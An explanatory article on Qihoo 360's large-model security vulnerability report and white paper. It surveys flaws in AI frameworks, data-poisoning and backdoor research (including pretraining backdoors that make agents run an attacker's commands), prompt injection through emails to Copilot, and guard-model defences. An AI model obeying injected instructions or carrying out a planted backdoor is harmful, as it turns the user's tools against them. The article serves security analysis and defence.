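# Qihoo 360's Large-Model Security Vulnerability Report and White Paper

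## The company, its documents and what the 2024 report lists

Qihoo 360 is a Chinese cybersecurity company that also builds its own language model. Two of its publications deal with the security of large models (大模型, the usual Chinese term for big AI models, most often language models). The Large-Model Security Vulnerability Report (大模型安全漏洞报告) lists flaws the company found in the open-source software that developers use to train and run such models and build products on them. The Large-Model Security White Paper (大模型安全白皮书) proposes ways to defend models already in use.

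### A security vendor with its own model

The company was founded in 2005 and trades on the Shanghai Stock Exchange as 360 Security Technology Inc., or 三六零 ("three-six-zero"). It calls itself an advocate of free internet security in its *2024年度环境、社会及管治（ESG）报告* (2025). The free software brings people to its browser and search engine, where it sells advertising. According to its official annual filing, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), revenue in 2024 was 7.95 billion yuan. Internet advertising and services brought in about 52% of that. "Security and other" brought in about 16%, and its revenue was down 27% from the previous year. The company made a net loss of 1.09 billion yuan and spent 3.2 billion yuan on research and development.

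Security is the company's public identity but a fairly small, shrinking part of its income, and management has staked its strategy on "AI plus security". Because the company sells protection, it gains from showing that AI software has many security flaws. That is a reason to look closely at how it counts them, but not to think they are imaginary, and outsiders can look up many of them in public records.

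A subsidiary, 360 Digital Security Group, is the security arm. Its president, Hu Zhenquan, released the white paper.

360 has two models with similar names. 360 Zhinao (360智脑) is a general-purpose language model with on the order of a hundred billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company released it on 29 March 2023 and has updated it several times, adding a reasoning version in December 2024. The 360 Security Model (360安全大模型) is a product for cybersecurity work such as detecting intrusions and blocking ransomware. Its version 3.0 came out in March 2024, and 360 gives it free to customers who buy its standard security products. 360 built the Security Model on Zhinao, according to 环球网's *报告:360安全大模型行业第一,稳站唯一AI实战应用企业*, a promotional article about a market ranking that put the product first.

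For the vulnerability report, 360 used the Security Model to read other people's code. The report lists no flaws in Zhinao, a model that 360 itself has to protect.

### Security, safety and the word anquan

Both Chinese titles contain the word anquan (安全), which can mean either security or safety. Security means keeping attackers out, while safety means that a system does no harm, whether or not anyone is attacking it. For example, it is a security problem if a stranger takes over the server that runs a chatbot, and a safety problem if the chatbot gives a patient false medical advice.

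Chinese writing on AI uses *anquan* to mean both safety and security. The journal editorial *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), which introduces a special issue on large models and *anquan*, uses it to mean safety, in the sense of a model's harmlessness and honesty. In its annual filing, 三六零 uses the word broadly, counting both hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact, and the theft of data from an organisation's knowledge base among the *anquan* problems of large models.

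The vulnerability report is mostly about security, as the word 漏洞 in its title ("vulnerability", or more literally "leak" or "hole") suggests. One chapter also covers improper output in its discussion of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. But the company's original findings are all about software that an attacker could break into, crash or misuse.

Some of 360's researchers have argued for this emphasis. Two members of its AI Security Lab and three researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology wrote the survey *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They object that existing research concentrates on "content safety", in which they include jailbreaks and backdoors, and overlooks flaws in the underlying software.

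### The documents and their dates

- **Probably late 2024:** the Large-Model Security Vulnerability Report, 24 pages long.
- **August 2025:** a report on the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software.
- **8 November 2025:** the Large-Model Security White Paper. Hu released it at a forum of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as 环球网's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025) reported.
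- **June 2026:** a report on using AI to find software flaws.
- **September 2026:** a report on how to evaluate the security of large models. 雷 (2026), in *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明*, dates the announcement to 17 September.

The first date is an inference. The PDF of the vulnerability report gives no date, author or department, and no known announcement gives the month of release. The report mentions a demonstration at Black Hat USA 2024, a security conference held that August, so it came out after that. Some of the flaws it lists have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, that date from late 2024. Every CVE number includes a year, and none in the report has a year after 2024. A release at the end of 2024 fits this evidence best, though early 2025 is possible.

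The white paper was released in November 2025. No edition from 2023 or 2024 has been found, though one may still exist. 环球网 describes the November event as a release and doesn't mention an update of an earlier text.

A third 360 document, *2024年度网络安全漏洞分析报告*, is easy to mistake for the vulnerability report because their names are nearly identical. It is a general review of the year's software flaws, including those in operating systems.

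### How 360 looked for flaws

The overview of 360's *大模型安全漏洞报告* describes the method in a single sentence. The Security Model analyzed the code of several open-source projects and assessed its risks. Researchers then used those analyses to audit the code and, according to 360, found nearly 40 flaws.

The sentence doesn't make clear how much of this the model did. The model may have identified the faulty lines for people to confirm, or it may have produced a useful map of unfamiliar code that helped people find the flaws themselves. Some of the attacks that 360 describes chain several weaknesses together, which looks more like the second possibility, but that is only an impression. To decide between them, a reader would need to know which flaws the model flagged first and how many of its warnings were false alarms, neither of which 360 reports.

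The report also leaves out how many projects the team examined. The team found flaws in 28, which would be alarming for AI software in general if it examined 30 projects, but much less so if it examined 500. Without the total, readers can use the report as a collection of cases but can't calculate how common flaws are.

360's June 2026 report gives more detail on some of these points and separates candidate flaws from verified ones, according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), which appears on a page that carries company publicity. The company says its audit of Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, found 13 previously unknown flaws, of which the project's developers had confirmed 12 and fixed 5. The 2024 report has no such breakdown.

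### The table

A table at the front of the report gives the name of each project, a short description of the flaw, and the CVE number if there is one. It has 35 rows, 23 of which have a CVE number.

The table's 35 rows are a little short of "nearly 40", but two of them, both for Intel software, name two flaws each, which brings the total to 37. The text also describes crashes that 360 could still trigger in the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and Paddle. Neither framework is in the table, so these crashes may account for the rest.

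Grouped by 360's own labels, the rows look like this:

| 360's label | Rows | Rows with a CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 15 | 10 |
| Path traversal or arbitrary file read | 5 | 3 |
| SQL injection or command injection | 4 | 1 |
| Sandbox or container escape | 3 | 3 |
| Denial of service (one row also has an information leak) | 3 | 2 |
| Memory corruption | 2 | 1 |
| API key leak, server-side request forgery, cross-site scripting (one row each) | 3 | 3 |
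| **Total** | **35** | **23** |

Remote code execution, the largest group, is usually the most serious kind of vulnerability a server can have. It lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine over a network. Path traversal lets an attacker make a program open files outside the folder it should stay in. In an injection attack, the attacker hides a command inside ordinary input, and the program passes it on to a database or the operating system. An escape lets code break out of a sealed environment (a sandbox or a container). Denial of service lets an attacker crash the program or stop it from responding.

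None of these types of flaw is new, and web developers have dealt with most of them for decades. Every row describes a software defect rather than a test of how a model behaves. The closest to an exception is an entry for PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data in plain language. In that entry, an attacker's prompt leads the model to write a harmful database query, which 360 classifies as SQL injection.

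The report divides its subject into three layers: the model and its data, the frameworks that train and run it, and the applications built on top. The flaws in the table belong to the second and third layers, and the chapters on those layers contain 360's own discoveries. The chapter on the model layer surveys known dangers, using attacks that other people carried out or studied.

The 28 projects are a mixed group. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, has four rows. PandasAI has three. Horovod, which spreads training over many machines, and Polyaxon, a platform for managing machine-learning work, have two each. The remaining 24 projects have one row each and include tools well known to people who build with language models, such as LangChain, Ollama, vLLM and Dify. Others are less closely connected to large models. Dask is a general library for parallel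 computing, D-Tale is a viewer for tables of data, and LightGBM builds decision trees. All of them can be part of an AI company's systems, but 360 uses the term loosely when it calls their bugs "large-model related".

The rows also differ in how far a reader can check them. The text discusses six of the projects in some detail, with code or a diagram for several. The other 22 appear only in the table. If one of those rows has a CVE number, readers can look up the flaw in public records. Eight rows have neither a number nor a discussion: LangChain, LangFlow, Intel's OpenVINO, vLLM, RAGFlow, Triton Inference Server, ComfyUI-Manager and Vanna. For these, the report gives only a project name and a label, so readers have to rely on 360's claim. Where there is no CVE number, 360 prints 暂无 ("none for now"), so it may have been waiting for some. A missing number is weak evidence against a flaw, since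 numbering takes time and developers sometimes dispute that a behaviour is a flaw.

### What the public records add

The table does not cover how serious each flaw is, which versions it affects, whether anyone has fixed it or who found it. The records for llama.cpp, the project with the most rows, provide some of this information.

Severity scores run from 0 to 10. The machine-written summary *CVE-2024-42479* gives that flaw a 10.0 because it lets an attacker write to any address in the program's memory. The other three flaws count as medium. CVE-2024-42478 and CVE-2024-42477 both score 5.3, and CVE-2024-41130, which crashes the program, scores 5.4.

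360's table labels two of those medium-scored flaws, CVE-2024-42478 and CVE-2024-42477, as remote code execution, but neither alone lets an attacker run a program on the victim's machine. The public record for CVE-2024-42478 describes a way to read memory, and CNVD's *llama.cpp全局缓冲区溢出漏洞* (2024), an entry in a Chinese national vulnerability database, gives the consequence of CVE-2024-42477 as a leak of data from memory. In the body of the report, 360 describes combining the memory write with these flaws to take control, so the label is accurate for the combined attack but overstates what either flaw does by itself. Because three of the 15 remote code execution rows are steps in that one attack, the table lists at most 13 separate ways to take over a machine.

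CNVD records that llama.cpp's developers patched CVE-2024-42477, which affects versions before b3561. This confirms a fix for one of the 35 rows. A CVE number shows only that someone recorded a flaw, which may still be unpatched.

The table does not name individual researchers, so its 23 numbers do not by themselves establish that 360 was first to find any of the flaws. The claim is plausible, since finding and reporting flaws is an established part of the company's work. 三六零 lists awards for 2024 from three national vulnerability databases, including CNVD. Readers can look for the name of a flaw's finder in the advisory that the affected project published.

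## What the report says goes wrong, layer by layer

The vulnerability report starts with the model itself and works outwards to the finished product.

### The model and its data

The chapter on the model layer covers data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial inputs and data leakage. 360 names only one of the papers it took its examples from.

An attacker poisons a model by slipping false or harmful examples into its training data. 360 writes that the attacker can corrupt a public dataset that developers download, or feed falsehoods to a chatbot whose makers retrain it on its conversations. To show that the danger is practical, 360 writes that 60 dollars is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets, and that as few as 100 poisoned samples can make a large model produce malicious output in many kinds of task. It credits both figures to research it doesn't name.

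They come from two papers about different kinds of data. The price comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of web addresses for images, with captions. Anyone who trains on them has to download the images, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls the images downloaded from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough domains to replace 0.01% of the images, though not their captions. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six have since added integrity checks, which reveal when a file has changed.

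The 100 samples come from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is a later, smaller stage of training that teaches a language model to follow written requests. The researchers added examples containing a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", to the tuning data of models with up to 11 billion parameters. The models then tended to classify hostile sentences as positive when they contained the phrase. The tuning data came to about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned ones made up roughly 2% of it, 200 times the share that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M. Readers can't combine the two figures into a price for corrupting a language model, although 360's wording suggests they can.

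Newer research makes poisoning look more worrying than those figures did. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, that was 0.00016% of the training data. A hundred documents were too few. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, was fairly harmless.

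An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in website comments would get in. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In their simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data, which is feasible with automated posting.

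The most serious recent result concerns agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and kept all later training clean. The models could still run an attacker's command on the user's machine when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of the two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

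Larger models aren't always more vulnerable, though. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and tuning on clean data removed more of it in larger models than in smaller ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. 360 illustrates this with a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. It gets "I'm so happy" right, but calls the same sentence negative if "Hey" comes first. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, replacing a model file in cloud storage, or uploading a tampered model to a sharing site with an innocent description. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally the rest of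 the time, and because nobody can audit a neural network's numbers the way an analyst audits an ordinary program.

360's real-world example is Hugging Chat Assistants, a service where people could build chatbots from models that others had customised. According to 360, a backdoored model there detected email addresses and leaked them through an image link in its reply. The model couldn't contact the attacker itself, so the leak depended on the user's device loading the image.

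An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the 2014 paper that 360 cites, researchers added noise to a photograph of a panda, too faint for people to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifted the pixels slightly that way. 360 puts jailbreaks in the same category, though they fit it only loosely because a jailbreak prompt doesn't have to look innocent. 360 also observes that a jailbreak is often only one step in a longer attack, and develops this idea at the end of the application chapter.

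Data leakage covers private information a model memorised in training, the hidden instructions its operator gave it, and facts about the model, such as its architecture. Attackers can extract some of this by sending many chosen questions and studying the answers. 360 gives no case of its own for data leakage, and this is the least developed part of the chapter.

### Memory errors and the cost of checking

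Frameworks such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Paddle give developers a convenient Python interface, but the heavy calculation runs in C++, which is fast but does little to stop a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory. Security researchers reported many such errors between 2020 and 2022. When 360 re-examined the frameworks, it discovered that developers hadn't fixed all of these errors, and it found new ones. It could still crash the latest versions of TensorFlow and Paddle by passing unusual values to certain functions.

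360 suggests two reasons why developers leave these errors alone. The first is that training repeats the same operations an enormous number of times, so every added check slows it down, and a slower framework loses its main selling point. The second is that the errors are hard to exploit. An attacker would have to choose both which function runs and what values it receives, and normally only the framework's user can do that. Anyone with that much control could probably run code on the machine already.

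For these reasons 360 partly accepts the developers' choice and calls it, to some extent, a trade-off between efficiency and security. The argument about exploitation is stronger than the one about speed, because 360 doesn't measure how much the missing checks would slow training or quote a developer who rejected a fix for that reason. But the exploitation argument holds only while strangers can't influence what reaches the vulnerable function, and frameworks often take in files and messages from strangers.

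### Model files that can run code

Frameworks accept training data as text, images, audio and video in many formats, and a flaw in the code that reads any of these formats could let an attacker use a malicious file to attack the machine. 360 raises this as a likely danger but doesn't describe a case.

The report's argument about model files is much better supported. Some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known is Pickle, Python's format for saving program objects, which PyTorch has used for models. Turning a Pickle file back into objects, called deserialization, means carrying out a list of instructions in the file, and those instructions can call any Python function. 360 therefore says that loading an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

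Other model formats share Pickle's problem. Keras, a library for building neural networks, can run code from a saved model that includes a custom layer, and TensorFlow's standard format can include operations that read and write files. The major frameworks' security guides tell users not to load models of unknown origin, or to load them only in a sandbox. 360 also cites a problem that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed in April 2024. A malicious Pickle model, together with a weakness in the platform's cloud setup, could give an attacker access to other customers' data.

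### Software that spreads work over many machines

Large models often need more computing power than one machine has, so frameworks divide the work among a cluster. The machines in a cluster trust one another, share resources and constantly exchange messages. If an outsider can send them messages, the whole cluster is at risk, including its expensive processors. After auditing popular frameworks, 360 concluded that "almost all" of them (几乎所有的框架) lacked a good security policy for distributed work. It presents three frameworks as representative.

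In llama.cpp, the weak point was the RPC server, a component that lets one machine pass calculations to others. It didn't check incoming data strictly enough, so a message could specify the memory address where the server would write. This flaw was central to 360's combined attack. The developers fixed it and a related read flaw in version b3561, according to *CVE-2024-42479* and OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024).

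360 took its diagram of the RPC server from the component's README file but left out the warning at the top of that file. In it, the developers call the component a "proof-of-concept" that is "fragile and insecure", and tell users never to run it on an open network (llama.cpp, 2024). An earlier version of the README lacks the warning, which was there by August 2024, the month the flaws became public. The developers may have added it in response, but it was in place before 360 finished its report.

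The fix didn't change the basic design. In *Root Cause*, a reviewer of the component's code wrote that it handles messages mostly sanely, and that the main weakness is the design, which has no authentication (a check on who is connecting) and no sandbox. In 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed another memory flaw in the same component. According to its *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the flaw again let anyone who could reach the server take control of it, until the developers fixed it in version b8492.

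Horovod differs from the other cases because its developers had tried to protect it. Its services exchange Python objects in a format that can run code when deserialized. Horovod checks each message's signature before deserializing it and shuts down some services when they are no longer needed. 360 got around both measures because another service in the cluster exposed the signing key and at least one vulnerable service stayed open throughout training. This let 360 execute code remotely on the cluster.

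### The dispute over Ray

Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, didn't check who was submitting work, so anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over the network could make it run code. 360 didn't discover this weakness, which had been public since November 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, and doesn't list Ray in its table of flaws.

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, denies that the missing check is a vulnerability. It argues in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray is meant to run other people's code, so anyone with access to the cluster can already run anything and gains no extra power from the missing check. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and makes users responsible for keeping untrusted machines away from it. The company also worried that a built-in login would give people false confidence, but promised to add one eventually as an extra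 layer. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label "Disputed".

360 replies that users often can't guarantee this isolation, citing widespread attacks in which a malicious web page used the victim's browser to reach a local copy of Ray. This confuses real attacks with a demonstration. Lumelsky (2024), in *0.0.0.0 Day*, reported that real attackers had broken into Ray clusters whose owners had accidentally exposed them to the internet. Researchers at the security company Oligo demonstrated the route through the browser.

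Later events support 360's broader point. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. Some are decoys set up to catch attackers, so the number of real victims is smaller. Ray has offered optional token authentication since version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, and Anyscale is working to make it the default, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). That version also fixed a flaw that let a web page reach Ray through a browser. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers had exploited, so the browser attacks that 360 described too early did eventually happen.

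Leaving out the login was a poor fit for the great many users who didn't isolate their clusters, because that design is safe only if everyone follows the instructions. Anyscale is right that a tool for running code has to run code, and a company that keeps its cluster isolated loses little from the missing login.

### How far "almost all frameworks" holds

The three cases are real, but they aren't enough to support a claim about almost all frameworks. 360 doesn't list the frameworks it audited for this purpose, define a "good" security policy or mention any framework that passed. It chose the examples itself, and a company looking for flaws will naturally write about the ones it finds. Its table names other distributed computing software, such as Dask, but you can't tell from a label like "remote code execution" whether the cause was a missing security policy or an ordinary coding mistake.

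The cases also differ. The llama.cpp component was experimental, Horovod had protections that failed, and Ray's developers left out authentication on purpose. 360 further claims that the vast majority of framework developers have put no effort into these problems and leave them to users. Ray and llama.cpp's warning fit that description well, but Horovod fits it poorly.

The claim holds in a narrower sense, since several widely used frameworks assumed a trusted network and did too little to protect users who didn't have one. Trend Micro, a security company, provides some outside evidence that users leave such software open. It found 80 llama.cpp servers exposed to the internet, 57 of them without authentication, although it didn't count those running the RPC component separately. 360 also fairly compares the frameworks with Spark and Kubernetes, older systems for processing data and managing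 clusters, which provide some authentication and security controls. Frameworks that run on top of them could do the same.

### Old web flaws in new applications

Some of the flaws in the application layer are ordinary software flaws that appear in AI products. Intel Neural Compressor, a tool for making models smaller and faster, has a component that accepts tasks over a network and records them in a database. Its code inserted the user's text directly into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. 360 also found a similar flaw involving operating-system commands.

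AnythingLLM, a tool for building chatbots that answer from a company's own documents, had a web address that returned the application's settings without requiring a login. The settings included API keys, the credentials for paid services such as OpenAI's models or Bing search, so a thief could use those services on the owner's account.

Both cases support 360's modest claim here that AI applications suffer from the usual web vulnerabilities. Developers have known for years how to prevent both faults.

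### From a user's sentence to a database query

A newer problem comes from plugins, which are tools a model can call to do things like search documents, query a database or run code. 360 argues that many plugins can do too much with too few limits, and PandasAI is its clearest example.

Suppose a manager asks PandasAI, "What were total sales by region last year?" Its SemanticAgent component has a model turn the question into a structured description that specifies which table to use, what to add up and how to group it. The software uses that description to generate a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It then runs the query and returns the answer, so the manager doesn't have to see any SQL.

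The flaw is in the last step, where PandasAI ran the model's query without checking or filtering it. If a user's prompt led the model to produce a harmful query, the database would run that too. 360 found that such a query could read and write important system files, which could lead to remote code execution.

360 classifies the PandasAI flaw as SQL injection, but it needs a different fix from the flaw in Intel's tool. In Intel's tool, the developer writes the command and the user supplies a value, so the software can keep the two apart. In PandasAI, the model writes the whole query from the user's words, so there is no fixed command to protect. The software instead has to restrict what any query can do, for instance by allowing it only to read certain tables. *深度实例分析*, a post by a Chinese researcher on the security forum Butian, similarly traces injection flaws in PandasAI, LlamaIndex and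 LangChain to a loss of control when natural language becomes untrusted code.

In 360's example, the attacker is the person typing. That matters most when PandasAI runs on a shared server, because a user can then attack someone else's machine. But the harmful text can also come from a third party. 360 describes a demonstration at Black Hat USA 2024 in which researchers sent a victim emails and Office files containing hidden instructions, which Microsoft's assistant Copilot followed when it read them. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

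### Sandboxes in Dify and ChatGPT

Some applications let the model write and run code. 360 points out that software can't reliably tell harmful code from useful code by looking for forbidden words, so developers usually run the code inside a sandbox.

Dify, a platform for building AI applications, has its own sandbox for running code in Python, Node.js and other languages. The sandbox relies on Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which operating system functions a program can call. 360 escaped the sandbox and ran code outside it with root privileges, which give full control of the system. The report attributes the escape to a defect in the isolation but doesn't explain the defect, so other developers can learn little from the case.

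360 contrasts Dify with ChatGPT, which it also got to run operating-system commands. That wasn't necessarily a security failure, because the commands ran inside gVisor, a Google sandbox that adds a layer between the code and the machine's operating system. 360 calls this a more mature solution, and it may well be, but 360 doesn't report trying to break out of the sandbox, so the comparison is expert opinion rather than a test result. Other applications use a restricted Python interpreter, which is often enough because their tasks are simple. In all these designs, safety depends on the quality of the sandbox and how the developer configures it, a problem security engineers faced long before language models.

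### Capability primitives

360 ends the application chapter with its most original idea. In traditional hacking, a primitive is a small ability that a flaw gives an attacker, such as reading or writing a piece of memory. An attacker can combine primitives to take over a program, as 360 did with llama.cpp. Attackers usually aim to run their own code, because that gives them full control.

An AI application may already be able to search private files, query databases, browse the web and run code. 360 calls these abilities "capability primitives" (能力原语). An attacker who can steer the model may be able to combine them to do serious damage without breaking the underlying software, so 360 suggests running code may no longer be an attacker's first choice.

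360's own discoveries only partly support this idea. With PandasAI, an attacker misuses the model's ability to write queries, but the attack still ends in ordinary code execution. The Dify flaw is a plain sandbox escape. The best illustration is the Hugging Chat case from the model chapter, in which an attacker combined two harmless abilities, reading what the user typed and displaying an image, to steal an email address. The Copilot demonstration also supports the idea, since the researchers gained influence over an assistant that could already read a victim's files. Neither case is 360's own work, and the report has no example of an attacker chaining several of a model's tools. The idea is a plausible forecast that becomes more relevant as developers give models more tools, but in 2024 the company had not yet shown it in the software it audited.

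## How 360 proposes to protect models, including its own

The vulnerability report never mentions Zhinao, 360's own model. To find out how 360 protects it, readers have to turn to speeches by company founder Zhou Hongyi, the documentation published with Zhinao, and descriptions of the security products 360 sells.

### Zhou's three kinds of risk

Zhou gave the fullest early account in a talk at a national computer security conference on 13 October, almost certainly in 2023. Sina reported the talk without giving the year, but 360 first released Zhinao in March 2023 and the article was online by June 2024.

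Zhou grouped the risks of large models into short, medium and long term. Short-term risks come from the model itself and include network attacks, data leaks and harmful output. In the medium term, he expected people to misuse models, for example by faking faces and voices to commit fraud. In the long term, more powerful AI could threaten human survival.

Zhou called the short-term risks the most urgent, and most of 360's proposals address them. Sina's account mentions no proposal aimed specifically at the survival risk, although Zhou's recommendation to keep people in charge of models is somewhat relevant to it.

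Zhou also argued that a specialised model inherits the safety problems of the general model underneath it. 360 builds other products on Zhinao, so it has a strong reason to secure that model first. The 2026 experiments on agent backdoors support his argument, because behaviour planted in pretraining survived later clean training.

### The four principles

360 said it had built its solution on four principles: safe, well-intentioned, trustworthy and controllable (安全、向善、可信、可控). It was already using them that August, when 环球网's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布* (2023), a promotional article, listed them as the basis of 360's models for businesses. By September 2025 "reliable" had replaced "safe", 环球网 reported. The principles are closer to a slogan than a technical standard, but 360 attached some specific measures to them.

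**Safe** seems to have meant ordinary network and data security. Sina doesn't define the term, but Zhou announced a product in the talk that included both, a "security butler" for other companies' models.

**Well-intentioned** meant using a small, specialised model to train and monitor the large model and keep the large model's output safe. A small model needs little compute and is quick to retrain when a new attack appears, but it may miss harmful requests that the large model can process, such as those written in code or in a rare language.

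**Trustworthy** was mostly about search. 环球网 described outdated knowledge and false answers as fatal defects for business use, and said a search engine could fix both by supplying fresh information to check answers against. In its example, Zhinao used search to answer a question about a recent news story in which diners in Shanxi rinsed their bowls with vinegar. This shows that search can keep a model up to date, but 360 gave no figures for how often it corrects false answers. Search also brings in text from strangers, which may be wrong or contain hidden instructions, like the emails in the Copilot demonstration. Relying on search suits the business of 360, which runs what the article calls China's second-largest search engine.

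**Controllable** had two meanings. In June 2023 Zhou said that a model should act as a "copilot" and that human will should play the key role in decisions, according to ET Net. In October he added an agent framework, software that gives the model tools and limits what it can do with them. A framework can restrict a model to an approved list of tools, but an attacker can misuse any tool on the list, as 360 argued in its vulnerability report a year later.

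The copilot idea also weakened over time. In a May 2025 speech reported by 环球网, Zhou described agents as future "digital employees" that could replace some human labour. If a person no longer approves each step, control depends much more on the software.

### What 360 reports about Zhinao's training

360 has released small, 7-billion-parameter versions of Zhinao for anyone to download. Each comes with a model card, a page where developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Model cards are a natural place to publish safety results, but the cards for Zhinao's first two generations have none.

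The April 2024 card reports scores on 11 benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, along with tests of how well the chat models handle long texts. The November 2024 card, for the second generation, gives more detail about training. 360 tuned that model on 500,000 examples and used a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to filter out poor ones. It then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. People ranked some of the pairs, and for others the reward model picked the best and worst of several answers that Zhinao had generated.

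This kind of training can make a model safer if the people ranking the answers favour safe ones, but 360 doesn't say what it asked them to favour. Its tests of the finished chat model cover conversation, following instructions and long texts. Neither card reports a jailbreak test, a rate of harmful answers or any safety-specific training. When 360 (2025) announced a third generation, it again led with capability rankings.

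360 may have done safety work without publishing the results, and its commercial Zhinao model is much larger than the models on the cards. But the cards don't help customers compare Zhinao's safety with a rival's.

Some of the setup instructions on the cards also carry risks that the vulnerability report describes. The sample code turns on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own Python code on the user's machine. This is common for models with an unusual design, and it's fine if the user trusts 360 and nobody has tampered with the files, but it carries the same risk as the Pickle files in 360's report. The sample server command accepts connections from other machines and doesn't set a password, much like the open Ray clusters that 360 criticised. The server software, vLLM, is in 360's table of flaws, but the table doesn't show whether the flaw affects version 0.3.3, which the cards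 recommend. These are quick-start examples and don't show how 360 runs its own service, but as a security company, 360 could have added a warning.

360's products use other companies' models as well as its own, Zhinao. In August 2024 the company built models from 15 developers into its AI assistant, according to TMTPost's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手* (2024). Its service for programmers offers a combined model that switches between Zhinao and Alibaba's Qwen depending on which performs better. Because 360 doesn't control how other companies train their models, it needs protection that works from outside the model.

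### A guard outside the model and security inside the platform

The November 2025 white paper proposes that kind of protection and security built into the software around the model. No public copy of the full text has turned up, so readers know its contents only through press accounts. The main one, by 环球网, largely repeats company material.

According to 环球网, the white paper deals with risks that arise while a model is running and proposes two kinds of defence:

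- **Bolt-on security** (外挂式安全) stands outside the model and responds to attacks as they happen. It relies mainly on a 360 product called 大模型卫士 (roughly, "large-model guard"). At the launch, Hu Zhenquan compared it to a bodyguard.
- **Platform-native security** (平台原生安全) is part of the software that companies use to build AI applications: the knowledge base that stores their documents, the platform for creating and running agents, and the program on the user's device. Hu compared it to built-in armour.

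环球网 doesn't explain how the guard works, but 360 described a similar product a few months earlier in a chapter of China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), an industry report by 12 organisations. The product, 智盾, checks each message before the main model sees it. It refuses "red line" requests, sends sensitive questions to a separate model trained to give safe answers, and passes only harmless questions to the main model. It then checks the main model's reply and cuts the reply off if it finds a violation.

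Suppose a bank puts this system in front of its customer chatbot. The system would send a question about mortgage rates to the bank's chosen model and refuse a request for help with money laundering. One advantage is that the bank can replace its model without rebuilding the guard, and 360 can update the guard without retraining the bank's model. But the protection depends on the guard sorting requests correctly. If it classifies an attack as harmless, the main model receives the attack, and if it is too strict, customers are refused answers to legitimate questions. 360 does not report how often either error occurs.

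The chapter also covers 智鉴, a scanner that looks for the kinds of problems described in 360's vulnerability report. It recognises AI services on a network, such as Ray and Ollama, and tests whether an attacker could exploit them. It also checks the components in a developer's project against known flaws. By 360's count in mid-2025, the scanner's databases held more than 70 test attacks and more than 500 recorded flaws. The scanner is the clearest link between 360's research and its products. It is probably also the least controversial part of 360's approach, because a customer can check whether a reported flaw is there.

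A text filter can't do much about an agent that has permission to delete files or query a database. Platform-native security is meant to address this by limiting permissions in the software that grants them, which makes sense. But 360 builds this security into its own platforms, so a company that builds its agents on another platform, such as Dify, would get only the outside guard unless it moved to 360's software.

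### Using models to govern models

360 sums up its approach in the slogan "using models to govern models" (以模治模). The idea goes back at least to the small supervising model of 2023. In August 2024, Zhou told China Daily (2024) that traditional security couldn't cope with AI-enhanced attacks and that defenders had to use AI too. By May 2025, he was using the slogan "using models to restrain models" (以模制模). The later version replaces 制 ("restrain") with 治 ("govern"), which is pronounced the same.

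A model can screen requests better than a list of banned words because attackers can phrase the same harmful request in countless ways. The list misses most of these phrasings, while a model can classify a request by its meaning. But the guard is also a language model, or something close to one, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it protects, and an attacker may find wording that gets past both.

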